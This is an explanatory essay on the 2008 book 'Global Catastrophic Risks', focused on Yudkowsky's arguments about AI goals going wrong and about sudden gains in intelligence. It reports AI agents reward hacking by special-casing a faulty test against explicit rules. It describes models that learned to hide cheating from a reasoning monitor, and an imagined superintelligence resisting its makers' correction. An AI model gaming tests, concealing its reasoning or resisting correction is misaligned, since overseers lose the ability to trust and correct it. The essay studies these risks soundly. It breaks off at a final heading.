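# "Global Catastrophic Risks" (2008) and the Oxford survey of extinction risk

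## The book and the kinds of evidence it uses

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) is a collection of 22 chapters on events that could kill millions of people or end human history. Its editors were Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Milan Ćirković of the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade. They conceived the project in 2004, while Ćirković was staying in Oxford, and Oxford University Press published the book on 3 July 2008. About 25 authors contributed, including physicists, an insurance specialist and a US appeals court judge. The cosmologist Martin Rees wrote the foreword. He asked readers to approach catastrophes as they do household insurance, by multiplying probability by consequences, and thought that by this measure several of the book's scenarios deserved more attention than they had received.

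The book's four parts cover background, risks from nature, risks from unintended consequences and risks from hostile acts. The editors call this grouping fairly arbitrary. For instance, they put pandemics under unintended consequences because travel and trade spread germs, though most of those germs arise naturally.

### What counts as a global catastrophe

Bostrom and Ćirković define a global catastrophic risk as one that might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They set no exact threshold, but a pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars would qualify, even if some region of the world escaped it, while an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does 10 billion dollars of damage would not. By this definition, global catastrophes have happened many times, and the editors' partial list includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the 1918 influenza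 and both world wars.

"Global Catastrophic Risks" grades a risk by its scope, intensity and probability. Scope ranges from one person to a locality, the whole world and all later generations. Intensity ranges from imperceptible to endurable to terminal, where terminal means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, and the 1918 influenza was global and endurable. A global catastrophic risk is at least global in scope and at least endurable in intensity. The worst of these are existential risks, which threaten to end Earth-originating intelligent life or to reduce its quality of life permanently and drastically. Nobody recovers from such an event, so people cannot learn how to prevent one by experiencing it first.

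The editors use "probability" to mean the best judgement that the available evidence allows. A risk can therefore exist only because people are ignorant. There may be no large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in the next few centuries, but there is a risk until astronomers have traced the orbits. The editors compare this to a cave that may contain a lion, which is unsafe for anyone who does not know whether the lion is there. The definition matters later because it includes dangers that most experts believe to be physically impossible.

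The book covers hazards as different as volcanoes and totalitarian states for practical reasons. Some hazards have similar effects. A large impact, a super-eruption and a nuclear war would each throw soot or dust into the atmosphere and cool the climate, so a larger grain reserve would help against any of them (in 2008 the world held about two months' supply). Studying the hazards also raises some of the same methodological problems. Finally, the risks need to be compared because money and attention are limited. A government that considers them one at a time may focus on whichever is in the news, or take a precaution against one danger that increases another.

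### Records of past disasters

The evidence is strongest for hazards that have left physical traces. William Napier's chapter on comets and asteroids draws on the craters left by past impacts, telescope surveys and calculations of how orbits evolve. An object more than a kilometre or two across could wreck civilisation. Napier estimates that one-kilometre bodies strike about once every 500,000 years over the long run, but he cannot exclude a rate of once every 100,000 years. Michael Rampino uses the higher rate in his chapter on volcanoes.

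The hazard from comets is still very uncertain. From the number of bright comets that arrive from the outer solar system, Napier estimates that about 3,000 active comets more than five kilometres across should be orbiting the Sun on paths like that of Halley's comet. Astronomers have found only a couple of dozen. The rest may have crumbled to dust and pose little danger. If they have gone dark instead, current searches would miss the smaller ones, and the true hazard could be more than double the estimate from visible objects.

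Rampino puts the rate of super-eruptions, which are tens to hundreds of times larger than any eruption in recorded history, at about one every 50,000 years. If the rate is steady, the chance in any one year is 1 in 50,000, and the chance in a century is about 100 divided by 50,000, or 0.2%. The same calculation for one-kilometre impacts gives 0.02% using Napier's central figure and 0.1% using the higher one. The volcanic figure is more likely too low than too high, because geologists have probably not found every old eruption.

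There is much less evidence about how many people such an eruption would kill than about how likely it is. The best-studied case is Toba, in Sumatra, which erupted roughly 75,000 years ago and expelled some 2,800 cubic kilometres of rock. Greenland ice holds about six years of heavy volcanic sulphate from around that date. To estimate the sulphate's effect on the climate, Rampino scales up from much smaller eruptions, such as Tambora in 1815, and draws on models of nuclear winter. He estimates that the globe cooled by 3 to 5°C for several years. Genetic studies suggest that the human population shrank to perhaps 4,000 people at about that time. Some researchers blame Toba, but others dispute the link. The 0.2% is therefore a somewhat reliable estimate of the chance of an eruption, but not of the chance of extinction.

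### A bound from physics

There is no record of a disaster at a particle collider, and the physicist Frank Wilczek argues that there never will be one. Critics had imagined three ways a collision could cause a disaster. It might make a tiny black hole that swallowed the planet. It might make a "strangelet", a lump of an unfamiliar kind of matter that converted ordinary matter on contact. Or it might tip empty space into a more stable state, creating a bubble with different physical laws that spread at nearly the speed of light. Wilczek argues against each scenario. The strangelet disaster, for example, would require four separate conditions, including that strangelets carry negative charge (otherwise they would repel atomic nuclei), and neither theory nor experiment suggests that any of the four holds.

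Wilczek also gives a more general argument, which relies much less on the theory being right. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, with energies beyond those of any planned collider. If such collisions had any appreciable chance of setting off a catastrophe, one would have happened by now, and astronomers have never seen anything that might be one. The chance per collision must therefore be minute, and colliders add few collisions to the natural total. The editors note that this argument assumes collisions in a machine do not differ from natural ones in some relevant way that physicists have overlooked.

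Unlike a crater count, this evidence gives only an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. That bound is only as reliable as the claim that a catastrophe would have left someone to notice it.

### Why survival proves little

Ćirković's chapter disputes the claim that, since nothing has wiped out humanity in the past million years, nothing is likely to. The evidence for that claim is subject to an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because only surviving observers can collect the evidence. Every species able to ask the question will find that it has survived so far, whether extinctions are common or rare, so its survival is only weak evidence of how common they are.

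Ćirković puts this into a small model. Let P be the probability that a certain catastrophe occurred in some stretch of the past, and Q the probability that the line leading to humans would have come through it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that observers who exist today have such a catastrophe behind them is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Suppose the catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening (P = 0.5) and the chance of surviving it was 10% (Q = 0.1). The formula gives 0.05 divided by 0.55, so observers who took their own history as a fair sample would estimate the hazard at about 9% when it was really 50%. As Q falls to zero, so does the apparent hazard, whatever the value of P, which makes the past least informative about the deadliest events.

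The effect does not bias all the evidence equally. Craters record only impacts that our ancestors survived, whereas a telescope survey counts the asteroids still in orbit and has no such bias. Among the collider scenarios, a strangelet that consumed a distant star would leave observers elsewhere, but a change in empty space would leave none, and Ćirković finds the cosmic-ray argument flawed in this second case. He also reports a solution that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark worked out in 2005. Earth-like planets in the habitable part of the galaxy are on average about 1.8 billion years older than the Earth. If sterilising disasters were frequent, nearly all observers would have appeared early, on those older planets, before disaster reached them. Because humans appeared late, Tegmark and Bostrom infer that such disasters strike a given neighbourhood at most about once in a billion years.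 The argument is therefore still reassuring, but it now relies on the ages of other planets rather than on human survival alone.

### Technologies that did not yet exist

When nobody has built a machine, there are no past events to count and no natural experiments to study, so these chapters base their arguments on what the technology ought to be able to do.

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder consider the risks of molecular manufacturing, a hypothetical method of using nanoscale machines to build objects with atomic precision. A desktop "nanofactory" could make many things, including another nanofactory, perhaps within hours or days. Productive capacity would then double repeatedly at little cost beyond energy and simple chemicals. Weapons would become cheap and plentiful, and new designs could be built in an afternoon. States would fear falling behind and might strike first. Phoenix and Treder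 conclude that, without adequate defences, the number of actors trying to possess the deadliest of these weapons must be kept as small as possible.

Some steps in this argument are supported by calculations. One design study estimated that production would use about 200 kilowatt-hours of energy per kilogram of product. Other steps are little more than informed speculation, and the two authors say that nobody had published a detailed study of the weapons. An argument of this kind can show that a danger is coherent and worth watching, but not how probable it is. Its conclusion can also fail if a single step is weak.

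The chapter on artificial intelligence belongs to the same class. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. He argues that its goals could go wrong and that its abilities could grow very suddenly.

Bostrom and Ćirković expected complaints about the speculative chapters and answered them in the introduction. They prefer rigorous methods where these apply, but argue that studying only the risks that allow them would be "misplaced scientism", since it would leave out many of the largest risks. They also reject a sharp division between scientific and speculative risks, because hazards differ by degree in how far they can be analysed. Peter Taylor's chapter on insurance lends them some support. A precise model of earthquakes or storms can still be wrong, and analysts who ignore that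 possibility because they cannot quantify it tend to underestimate extreme events. These are good reasons to include the speculative chapters, but they do not make the chapters' conclusions more probable. The editors also warn readers not to judge how serious a risk is by the number of pages devoted to it.

### Putting numbers where there are none

Governments have to set budgets even when no one can estimate a disaster's probability. Richard Posner, the appeals court judge, proposes that analysts work backwards from the budget. Since expected cost is probability times loss, dividing what a government spends on preventing a disaster by the loss it would cause gives the probability its spending implies. In the editors' example, spending 1 million dollars a year to prevent a disaster that would do 1 billion dollars of damage implies a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. If the actual risk seems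 higher, the government may be spending too little.

Posner applies this to bioterrorism. He imagines an attack that kills 100 million Americans, values each life at 7 million dollars, and rounds the total up to 1 quadrillion dollars to allow for the wider damage. The United States was then spending about 2 billion dollars a year on prevention. That spending implies an annual probability of 1 in 500,000, which seemed too low to him.

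Posner's figure describes a policy rather than the likelihood of the disaster, and he is careful about what he infers from it. The 2 billion dollars might already have cut the danger from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, leaving no further precautions worth buying. The editors make the same point with their own example: if 1 million dollars pays for every possible precaution, a higher probability is no reason to spend more. The method also needs an independent estimate to compare with the implied one, and there was none for the speculative risks.

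Expert judgement is an obvious source of independent estimates. Seth Baum, then at Pennsylvania State University, reviewed the book for the journal *Risk Analysis* and thought its most glaring methodological gap was that it didn't discuss expert elicitation, a structured procedure for drawing probability estimates from experts, or the related Delphi technique. He also found some chapters clearly more authoritative than others and noticed that several had missing references. But he admired the book's near-comprehensive range and called it an invaluable resource. He was particularly glad of the chapters on AI and nanotechnology, topics that lacked strong institutional research support.

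The criticism is fair, because the book reports opinions but has no chapter on how to collect them well. The introduction mentions a standing bet by Graham Allison, a specialist in nuclear terrorism, who offered odds of 51 to 49 that terrorists would carry out a nuclear strike within ten years unless governments took radical new steps. The ten years passed without one, though a single miss at nearly even odds is weak evidence about his judgement. The editors also describe a 2007 World Economic Forum survey that defined some risks so vaguely that nobody could tell, even afterwards, whether they had occurred. They sensibly concluded that risks must be defined before people are asked for probabilities. In July 2008, at the conference that launched the book, Bostrom's institute circulated its own informal survey.

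### Where the editors placed AI

In 2008 Bostrom and Ćirković listed nuclear war, biotechnology and social or economic collapse among the risks that were already substantial or would become so within a decade or so. They placed AI, along with molecular manufacturing and totalitarianism, among the potentially existential risks that might rise over a somewhat longer period. They wrote that the risk from AI was neither ongoing nor imminent, and that it was more open to dispute than pandemics as a cause for concern. But they thought that AI beyond the human level was arguably the main long-term challenge to the future of humanity.

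Eighteen years later governments were commissioning scientific reviews of the subject. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues published the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that February. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The news site heise online reported in *AI Safety Report 2026* that the review had found AI systems better at operating autonomously than before, with a remaining risk of losing control of them. Unlike Yudkowsky in 2008, the reviewers had working systems to test. However, according to CADE's summary, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, evaluations before release do not always predict how a system will behave in the real world, and progress up to 2030 could slow, level off or speed up.

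## Yudkowsky's argument that an AI's goals could go wrong

Yudkowsky concedes at the start of his chapter that the kind of evidence available for asteroids or colliders doesn't exist for AI. He thinks this should make people worry more, because their biases tend to be strongest when they have little information. He sees the greatest danger as people deciding too early that they understand AI. The first half of the chapter covers why people expect an AI to behave well and what its builders would need to know to justify that expectation.

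### Predicting minds unlike our own

People usually predict what someone will do by imagining themselves in that person's place. This works because human minds are very alike, and Yudkowsky gives an evolutionary reason for this. Suppose a complex adaptation needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. On average, only one individual in 1,024 (2^10) would have the complete set, so natural selection would have almost nothing to act on. Complex adaptations can evolve only from parts that are already common, and they end up in every member of the species. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Similarly, people in every known culture feel joy, fear and disgust, and show them with the same facial expressions.

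The method fails for minds with a different origin, but people keep using it without noticing. Yudkowsky cites a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil, whose subjects firmly believed that God could be in many places at once but retold stories about him as if he were in one place, doing one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered the whole Earth, and made the same mistake to a lesser degree. Many biologists before the 1960s made a related mistake when they expected natural selection to produce results that people would find pleasant, and invented reasons why it should.

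Possible AIs vary far more than humans do. Yudkowsky writes that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. But engineers might build only a small, fairly human-like part of that range, for example by training their systems on human writing, as they later did.

### From capability to target

Yudkowsky also thinks that people underrate what a superintelligence could do, because the word "intelligence" makes them think of a gifted chess player rather than the difference between humans and other animals. Intelligence in this sense includes persuasion and long-term planning, and it enabled humans, who have no claws or armour, to develop guns and money.

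Predicting what an AI will do requires a premise about its motives as well as its power. Yudkowsky calls leaving out motive the fallacy of the giant cheesecake, as in the argument that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them. Anyone who argues that AI will wipe out humanity, or save millions of lives, just because it could is making the same mistake.

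"Motive" is a rather human word, so Yudkowsky replaces it with a more general idea, the optimization process, which is a system that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Natural selection is one example. A car designer is another, since hardly any arrangement of a Toyota Corolla's atoms would make a working car. It is often easier to predict where such a process will end up than the steps it will take. When a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can't predict the turns, but he knows they will end up at the airport.

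He knows this only because he knows where the friend is heading. Nobody knows the target of an arbitrary AI, and there is no general method of finding it. A theorem of computer science shows that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, even whether it multiplies numbers correctly. Engineers can still build chips that multiply, because they choose designs they understand. A civil engineer picks one bridge design and calculates that it will carry 30 tons, without having to show that bridges in general stand up. Yudkowsky wants AI builders to meet this standard by choosing a particular system whose good effects they can justify in advance. He feared that they would instead combine algorithms that worked, without understanding the whole, and assume that the result would be friendly. Large language models fit the first part of that description fairly well, since developers train them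 on data and understand only some of what goes on inside.

So far, Yudkowsky's argument is about the burden of proof. It gives good reason not to assume that an AI is safe, but he needs his examples of failure to show that an AI built without deep understanding would be dangerous.

### Friendly AI and the hope of proof

Yudkowsky uses "Friendly AI", with a capital F, for both an AI built with specified, beneficial motives and the knowledge needed to build one. People often told him that the project was hopeless, because a powerful enough AI could rewrite its own code and remove whatever its makers had put there. He replies that this is another case of the giant cheesecake fallacy, which assumes that an AI will do something because it can. An AI able to change its goals would still need a motive to do so, and its existing goals may well give it reason not to. He would not knowingly take a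 pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not now want people to die.

An AI might still change its goals by accident, and Yudkowsky used chip design to suggest how it might avoid this. To verify a chip with 155 million transistors, a human engineer chooses the intermediate steps of a proof, a theorem-proving program fills in the details, and a simple checker confirms each line. Such a proof is as reliable with ten billion steps as with ten. In 2008 neither people nor programs could do this alone, because people made too many errors and programs had too many possible proofs to search. Yudkowsky suggested that an advanced AI might be both inventive and reliable enough to prove that each change to its code kept its goals intact. He offered this as one possibility and did not develop it.

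Part of this hope has held up well. By late 2026 AI systems were writing long proofs that computers could check. But a computer can only check claims that are stated formally. A chip designer can say exactly what it means to multiply two numbers, but nobody has an agreed formal statement of what it means for an AI to be good for people. Without one, an AI might use flawless proofs to keep a bad goal through any number of revisions.

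### Means, ends and smiley faces

Yudkowsky calls it a philosophical failure when someone builds an AI to do the wrong thing, so that even success would not help anyone. His example is a programmer who believes in communism and builds an AI to bring it about. He points out that the first communists were mostly idealists who wrongly predicted that workers would become happier and better off. An AI with communism as its fixed goal might discover this error and still pursue communism, because the programmer had given it a means instead of an end. He says the same of libertarianism or any other favourite system.

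Yudkowsky's remedy is to leave questions of fact to the AI. If programmers had built an AI before Copernicus, it could have worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, provided the programmers understood how to learn from evidence. Similarly, a programmer who wants a machine to play better chess than he does cannot tell it which moves to make. He has to specify what counts as winning and let it search for the moves. But human welfare is harder to specify than a win at chess.

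A technical failure is building an AI that does not work the way its makers think it does. Yudkowsky took his example from a 2001 article by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard proposed that simple machines first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful ones as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them.

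Yudkowsky compares this plan with a well-known story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network also correctly sorted another 100 photographs that they had held back from training, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky could find no first-hand report and warns that the story may be apocryphal, so it serves only as an illustration. He then asks whether a network trained on smiling people would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If so, a superintelligence that took its values from that network might fill the galaxy with molecular smileys.

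Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008), published a month after the book, calculates how many concepts a neural network could learn from labelled images. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" sorts these into images that count and images that do not, which can be done in 2^(2^65,536) ways. A vast number of these concepts will fit any realistic set of labelled examples but classify other images differently, and which one the network learns depends on its learning method. The calculation shows that examples alone cannot determine a concept, but not that the network is likely to learn a wrong one, because learning methods do not choose at random. Children also see too few examples to rule out every other concept, yet they mostly learn what their parents mean by a smile.

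### Why good behaviour in development settles little

The smiley-face failure would not show up early. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by doing what people ask, so it does its tasks as its makers intended. It cannot yet make molecular smileys, so nobody has a reason to tell it that they do not count. Once it is superintelligent and has its own means of manufacture, it can make them, and if its makers try to correct it, it may resist and will probably win. A sound AI and a flawed one could therefore behave the same way during development.

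This could happen even if the AI learned exactly which human expressions count as smiles. Yudkowsky imagines it wiring someone's face into a permanent smile and making copies. A training set also could not cover every future case. An AI could not learn from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether switching off a patient's life support is murder, because nobody in ancient Greece had to decide that.

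The argument is strongest if an AI suddenly becomes much more capable after testing. If its abilities grew slowly, people could watch it in each new situation and correct mistakes as they appeared. Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, but that claim needs separate support.

### Hibbard's objections

Yudkowsky circulated a draft of the chapter on several mailing lists in June 2006. Hibbard (2006) objected in *Re: Two draft papers* that he had never proposed using the kind of network the army used, and that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do. He had also published a revised design in 2004, in which the AI would keep learning what human happiness looks like, with people's agreement as its reward, and would separately learn how to bring that happiness about.

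Hibbard (2006) was more sharply critical in *Reply to AIRisk*, accusing Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns from rewards, with one algorithm. He also found the smiley-face story contradictory because it required an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a human face from a drawing.

On the choice of algorithm, Yudkowsky (2006) replied under the same subject line that the problem applied to learning from examples in general, and that Hibbard had not produced an algorithm that avoided it. On 12 June he addressed the charge of contradiction at more length. He agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley from a smile, but said that intelligence did not guarantee it would classify them as its makers hoped, because the classification they want is not in the pictures. An AI might know what its makers had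 meant without caring about it. He had written in the draft that the AI is the code, not a reader who is handed the code to check for mistakes. The chapter allows that programmers might write code that makes the AI care about what they meant, but treats this as a major challenge in itself. If they defined caring as maximising their own satisfaction, for instance, the AI might rewrite their brains.

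Hibbard answered that people largely agree on what a human is, and that an intelligent enough system would learn this consensus if it were rewarded for agreeing with humans. Yudkowsky had already objected that such a system might count tiny speakers chirping approval as agreement, just as it might count a smiley as a smile. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on the charge of contradiction, because a system can recognise a distinction without having a goal that respects it. But Hibbard's prediction that capable systems would classify things much as people do was reasonable, and it could be tested fairly soon.

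Hibbard later proposed a more elaborate design in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), writing that experience suggested simple designs would not work. His design included a filter against actions that corrupt the AI's source of reward, and he thought the chances of proving its ethical properties were very low. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) retells Yudkowsky's fable and repeats the original objection that reducing happiness to a count of smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence.

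### What language models changed

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave sensible answers to everyday moral questions and generally did what its users meant. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, should therefore regard alignment as easier than they had believed. Alignment is the task of getting AI to act on human intentions and values.

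Barnett said MIRI had described two hard problems: specifying a function that says how good any outcome is, and getting an AI to care about it. He did not accuse MIRI of predicting that AI would fail to understand human values. He thought GPT-4 was well on the way to solving the first problem adequately, because anyone could ask it to judge an outcome and get an answer nearly as good as an ordinary person's. He did not claim to have solved the second. To show that MIRI had once worried about both, he cited Yudkowsky's story of a genie that is asked to get someone's mother out of a building and does so by throwing her out. He also cited a 2017 talk in which MIRI's Nate Soares discussed *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares had called this a pretty realistic picture of AI.

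The MIRI researchers replied that they had always thought most of the difficulty lay in getting an AI to care. Soares added that answering ethical questions as well as a person does is not enough. A superintelligence would search much harder than people do for ways to satisfy its goal, so the goal has to stay good in cases that people could not easily judge with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Another critic compared consulting GPT-4 to phoning a stranger and asking what is good, which is also easy to program but does not solve the problem. Defenders of Barnett thought this unfair, because a language model inside an AI, unlike a stranger, could share the whole context of a decision. Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early.

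A year later, Barnett restated his case more simply, arguing that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intends and do not pursue a slightly flawed goal to a literal extreme. This weakens the chapter's examples more than its argument. A modern model would not mistake a molecular smiley for a happy person, and to that extent Hibbard's prediction has come true. But Yudkowsky was concerned with an AI that, unlike GPT-4, had outgrown its makers' control.

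### Passing the test and missing the intent

Researchers have since studied reward hacking, in which a system earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on it with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent could therefore pass only by disobeying, for example by writing a program that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer it expected.

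When working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' code, which labeled each submission as accepted or not. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Accepted cheats had a similar effect on every OpenAI model in the study and on two small open models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

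These agents had been told what people wanted, since the rule was in every agent's instructions. The result supports Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing an intention and acting on it. It also shows on a small scale why good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. The model and the rule stayed the same, but a developer who tested gpt-5.6-luna only on its own would have found it fairly honest.

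A more charitable reading is that the agents took acceptance as permission. Some of them gave this as their reason, and when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But permission cannot be the whole explanation, because in one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. They may simply have copied code that worked.

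Vaid had predicted the effect of acceptance from the finding in social psychology that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's opening premise, because in this case an analogy with people did help predict what AI systems would do.

The experiments do not show how often agents cheat in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The models were also already trained, whereas Yudkowsky was worried about what training puts into them. A 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which Vaid summarises, comes closer to that concern. It found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning could detect cheating on coding tasks. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and optimised strongly, the models went on cheating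 but wrote reasoning that concealed it. This is much like what Yudkowsky feared, although these models had no power to stop their developers from correcting them.

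## Yudkowsky's argument about sudden gains in intelligence

Yudkowsky's main argument for a sudden jump in intelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which each change an AI makes to its own design could also make it better at finding the next one. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 and called the result an intelligence explosion.

Evolution and human inventors also build on earlier successes, but neither changes itself much. Evolution has worked by mutation and selection throughout, apart from rare innovations such as sex. People developed science with brains much like those of 10,000 years ago. But an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the inventing. Yudkowsky concludes that it might pass some threshold and then improve enormously in a short time.

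### Fermi's reactor

Sceptics replied that AI research had always been slow. Yudkowsky answers them with the story of the first nuclear reactor, which he takes from the historian Richard Rhodes. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later Enrico Fermi's team was stacking graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. A uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits, and these can split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

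Fermi calculated that the pile would reach k = 1 between its 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942 his team pulled out the last control rod in stages. Each time the neutron count rose and then levelled off, until in mid-afternoon it kept climbing. The factor had reached 1.0006. A generation of neutrons lasted about a tenth of a second, so there were about 1,200 generations in two minutes, and

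1.0006^1,200 ≈ 2.05.

The intensity therefore doubled every two minutes. With a factor of 0.9994, it would have halved in that time (0.9994^1,200 ≈ 0.49). Fermi could control the pile only because a small fraction of the neutrons, fewer than one in a hundred, came out several seconds late, which slowed the average generation. If the pile had reached a factor of 1.0006 without those late neutrons, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second.

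Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that slow research can produce a fast machine. The physicists needed years to build the pile, but once it worked it ran at the speed of nuclear reactions. They also added material steadily, yet the pile's behaviour changed completely when k passed 1. Similarly, an AI in which each improvement leads to 1.0006 further improvements would behave very differently from one in which it leads to 0.9994.

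The analogy assumes that k stays constant. During a short run, one uranium nucleus is about as easy to split as the next, but improvements to a design may get harder as engineers use up the easy ones. Suppose k starts at 1.0006 and falls by 0.000001 with each generation. The neutron intensity stops growing after 600 generations, at about 20% above its starting level, and then falls. Neutron intensity stands for the AI's rate of improvement, so the AI would still be getting better, but there would be no explosion. Fermi could calculate k in advance from measurements, but nobody can do this for an AI, or even say exactly what counts as one improvement.

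Yudkowsky addressed diminishing returns in a June 2008 blog post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He pointed out that evolution put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors and did not seem to need exponentially more time for each further gain in intelligence. This is some evidence about returns in the range between apes and humans, but little evidence about returns above it. Yudkowsky admitted that he was reasoning by analogy.

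### Other grounds for expecting a jump

Yudkowsky also thought that an AI might improve suddenly even if only humans worked on it. Selection enlarged our ancestors' brains gradually over millions of years, and the human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yet within a few tens of thousands of years, people went from living in caves to building skyscrapers. A steady change in the brain apparently produced an abrupt change in what it could do. However, people with modern brains were foragers for most of that time, which suggests that accumulated knowledge explains much of the progress.

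A jump might also come from a sudden purchase of hardware. Yudkowsky imagined a promising prototype that attracted 100 million dollars, enough to buy a thousand times as much computing power. He doubted that this would make the AI a thousand times as intelligent, but he had no way to calculate the effect. By outside estimates, OpenAI later used well over a thousand times as much computation to train GPT-4, released in 2023, as it had used for GPT-2 in 2019. The gain in ability was large, but it came in several steps over four years.

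His last reason is that steady progress could look sudden to people. They think of a village idiot and Einstein as opposite ends of a scale, but on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees the two are almost at the same point. An AI improving steadily might seem stupid for years and then pass through the whole human range in a month. Yudkowsky did not find this exact story plausible, mainly because he expected improvement to be far from steady.

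In practice, AI has not passed through the range of human ability all at once, because its abilities are uneven. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the length of tasks leading models could complete was doubling every four months. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR later asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

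Yudkowsky said that he could not make a precise calculation from a confirmed theory, and he refused to give narrow confidence intervals. But he thought sharp jumps in intelligence were more likely than not. He also favored assuming a large jump for practical reasons, because it was the cautious assumption and it discouraged people from building AI they did not understand. These are reasons to prepare for a jump, but they do not make one more probable.

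### Hanson's opposing case

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the question online with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had written the book's chapter on social collapse. Hanson also expected dramatic change, and guessed that the economy might come to double every week to month. But he doubted that one machine or small team would leave everyone else behind. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) reproduces Hanson's later description of this "local" explosion, in which a team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI software and races ahead.

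Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would help them build still better ones. By 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was unusually well placed to start a loop of self-improvement, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought a few more key insights would not have saved it, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

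He found the same pattern in economic history. Farming and industry each greatly sped up growth, but no single group kept the gains, because knowledge leaked and others copied it. He expected the gains from AI to spread in the same way.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not improved the brains that designed them, so the loop was weak. In an AI that could rewrite itself, he expected the loop either to achieve little or, above some threshold, to produce runaway improvement. He also complained that Hanson modeled AIs as cheap humans, without allowing for bigger, faster or different ones. A chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's brain volume, but four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one human.

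Hanson answered that economists had spent decades testing their models of growth, while Yudkowsky's theory was new and fitted history poorly. Hanson's example was writing, which was central to the theory even though few early farmers could write and writing did little for farming. Yudkowsky thought the economists' experience was of limited use because they had studied only humans.

They also disagreed about how fast an AI could gain power. Hanson was struck by Yudkowsky's guess that an AI might go from weak and unnoticed to taking over the world within a few weeks. Yudkowsky replied that an ordinary processor could perform 10^15 operations one after another in a week. That is a lot of computation, but an AI may need more than computation to improve, since it may also have to wait for the results of experiments.

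Yudkowsky later claimed that events had supported his view over Hanson's. In one respect they did. Hanson had thought well of Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and systems that learn from data have far surpassed it. But the leading systems came from large companies that spent billions and had close rivals, which is closer to what Hanson expected than to a small team with one great insight. The main question, whether AI will gain intelligence suddenly, is still open because AI has only recently begun to do much of the research on AI.

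### How fast AI is now improving AI

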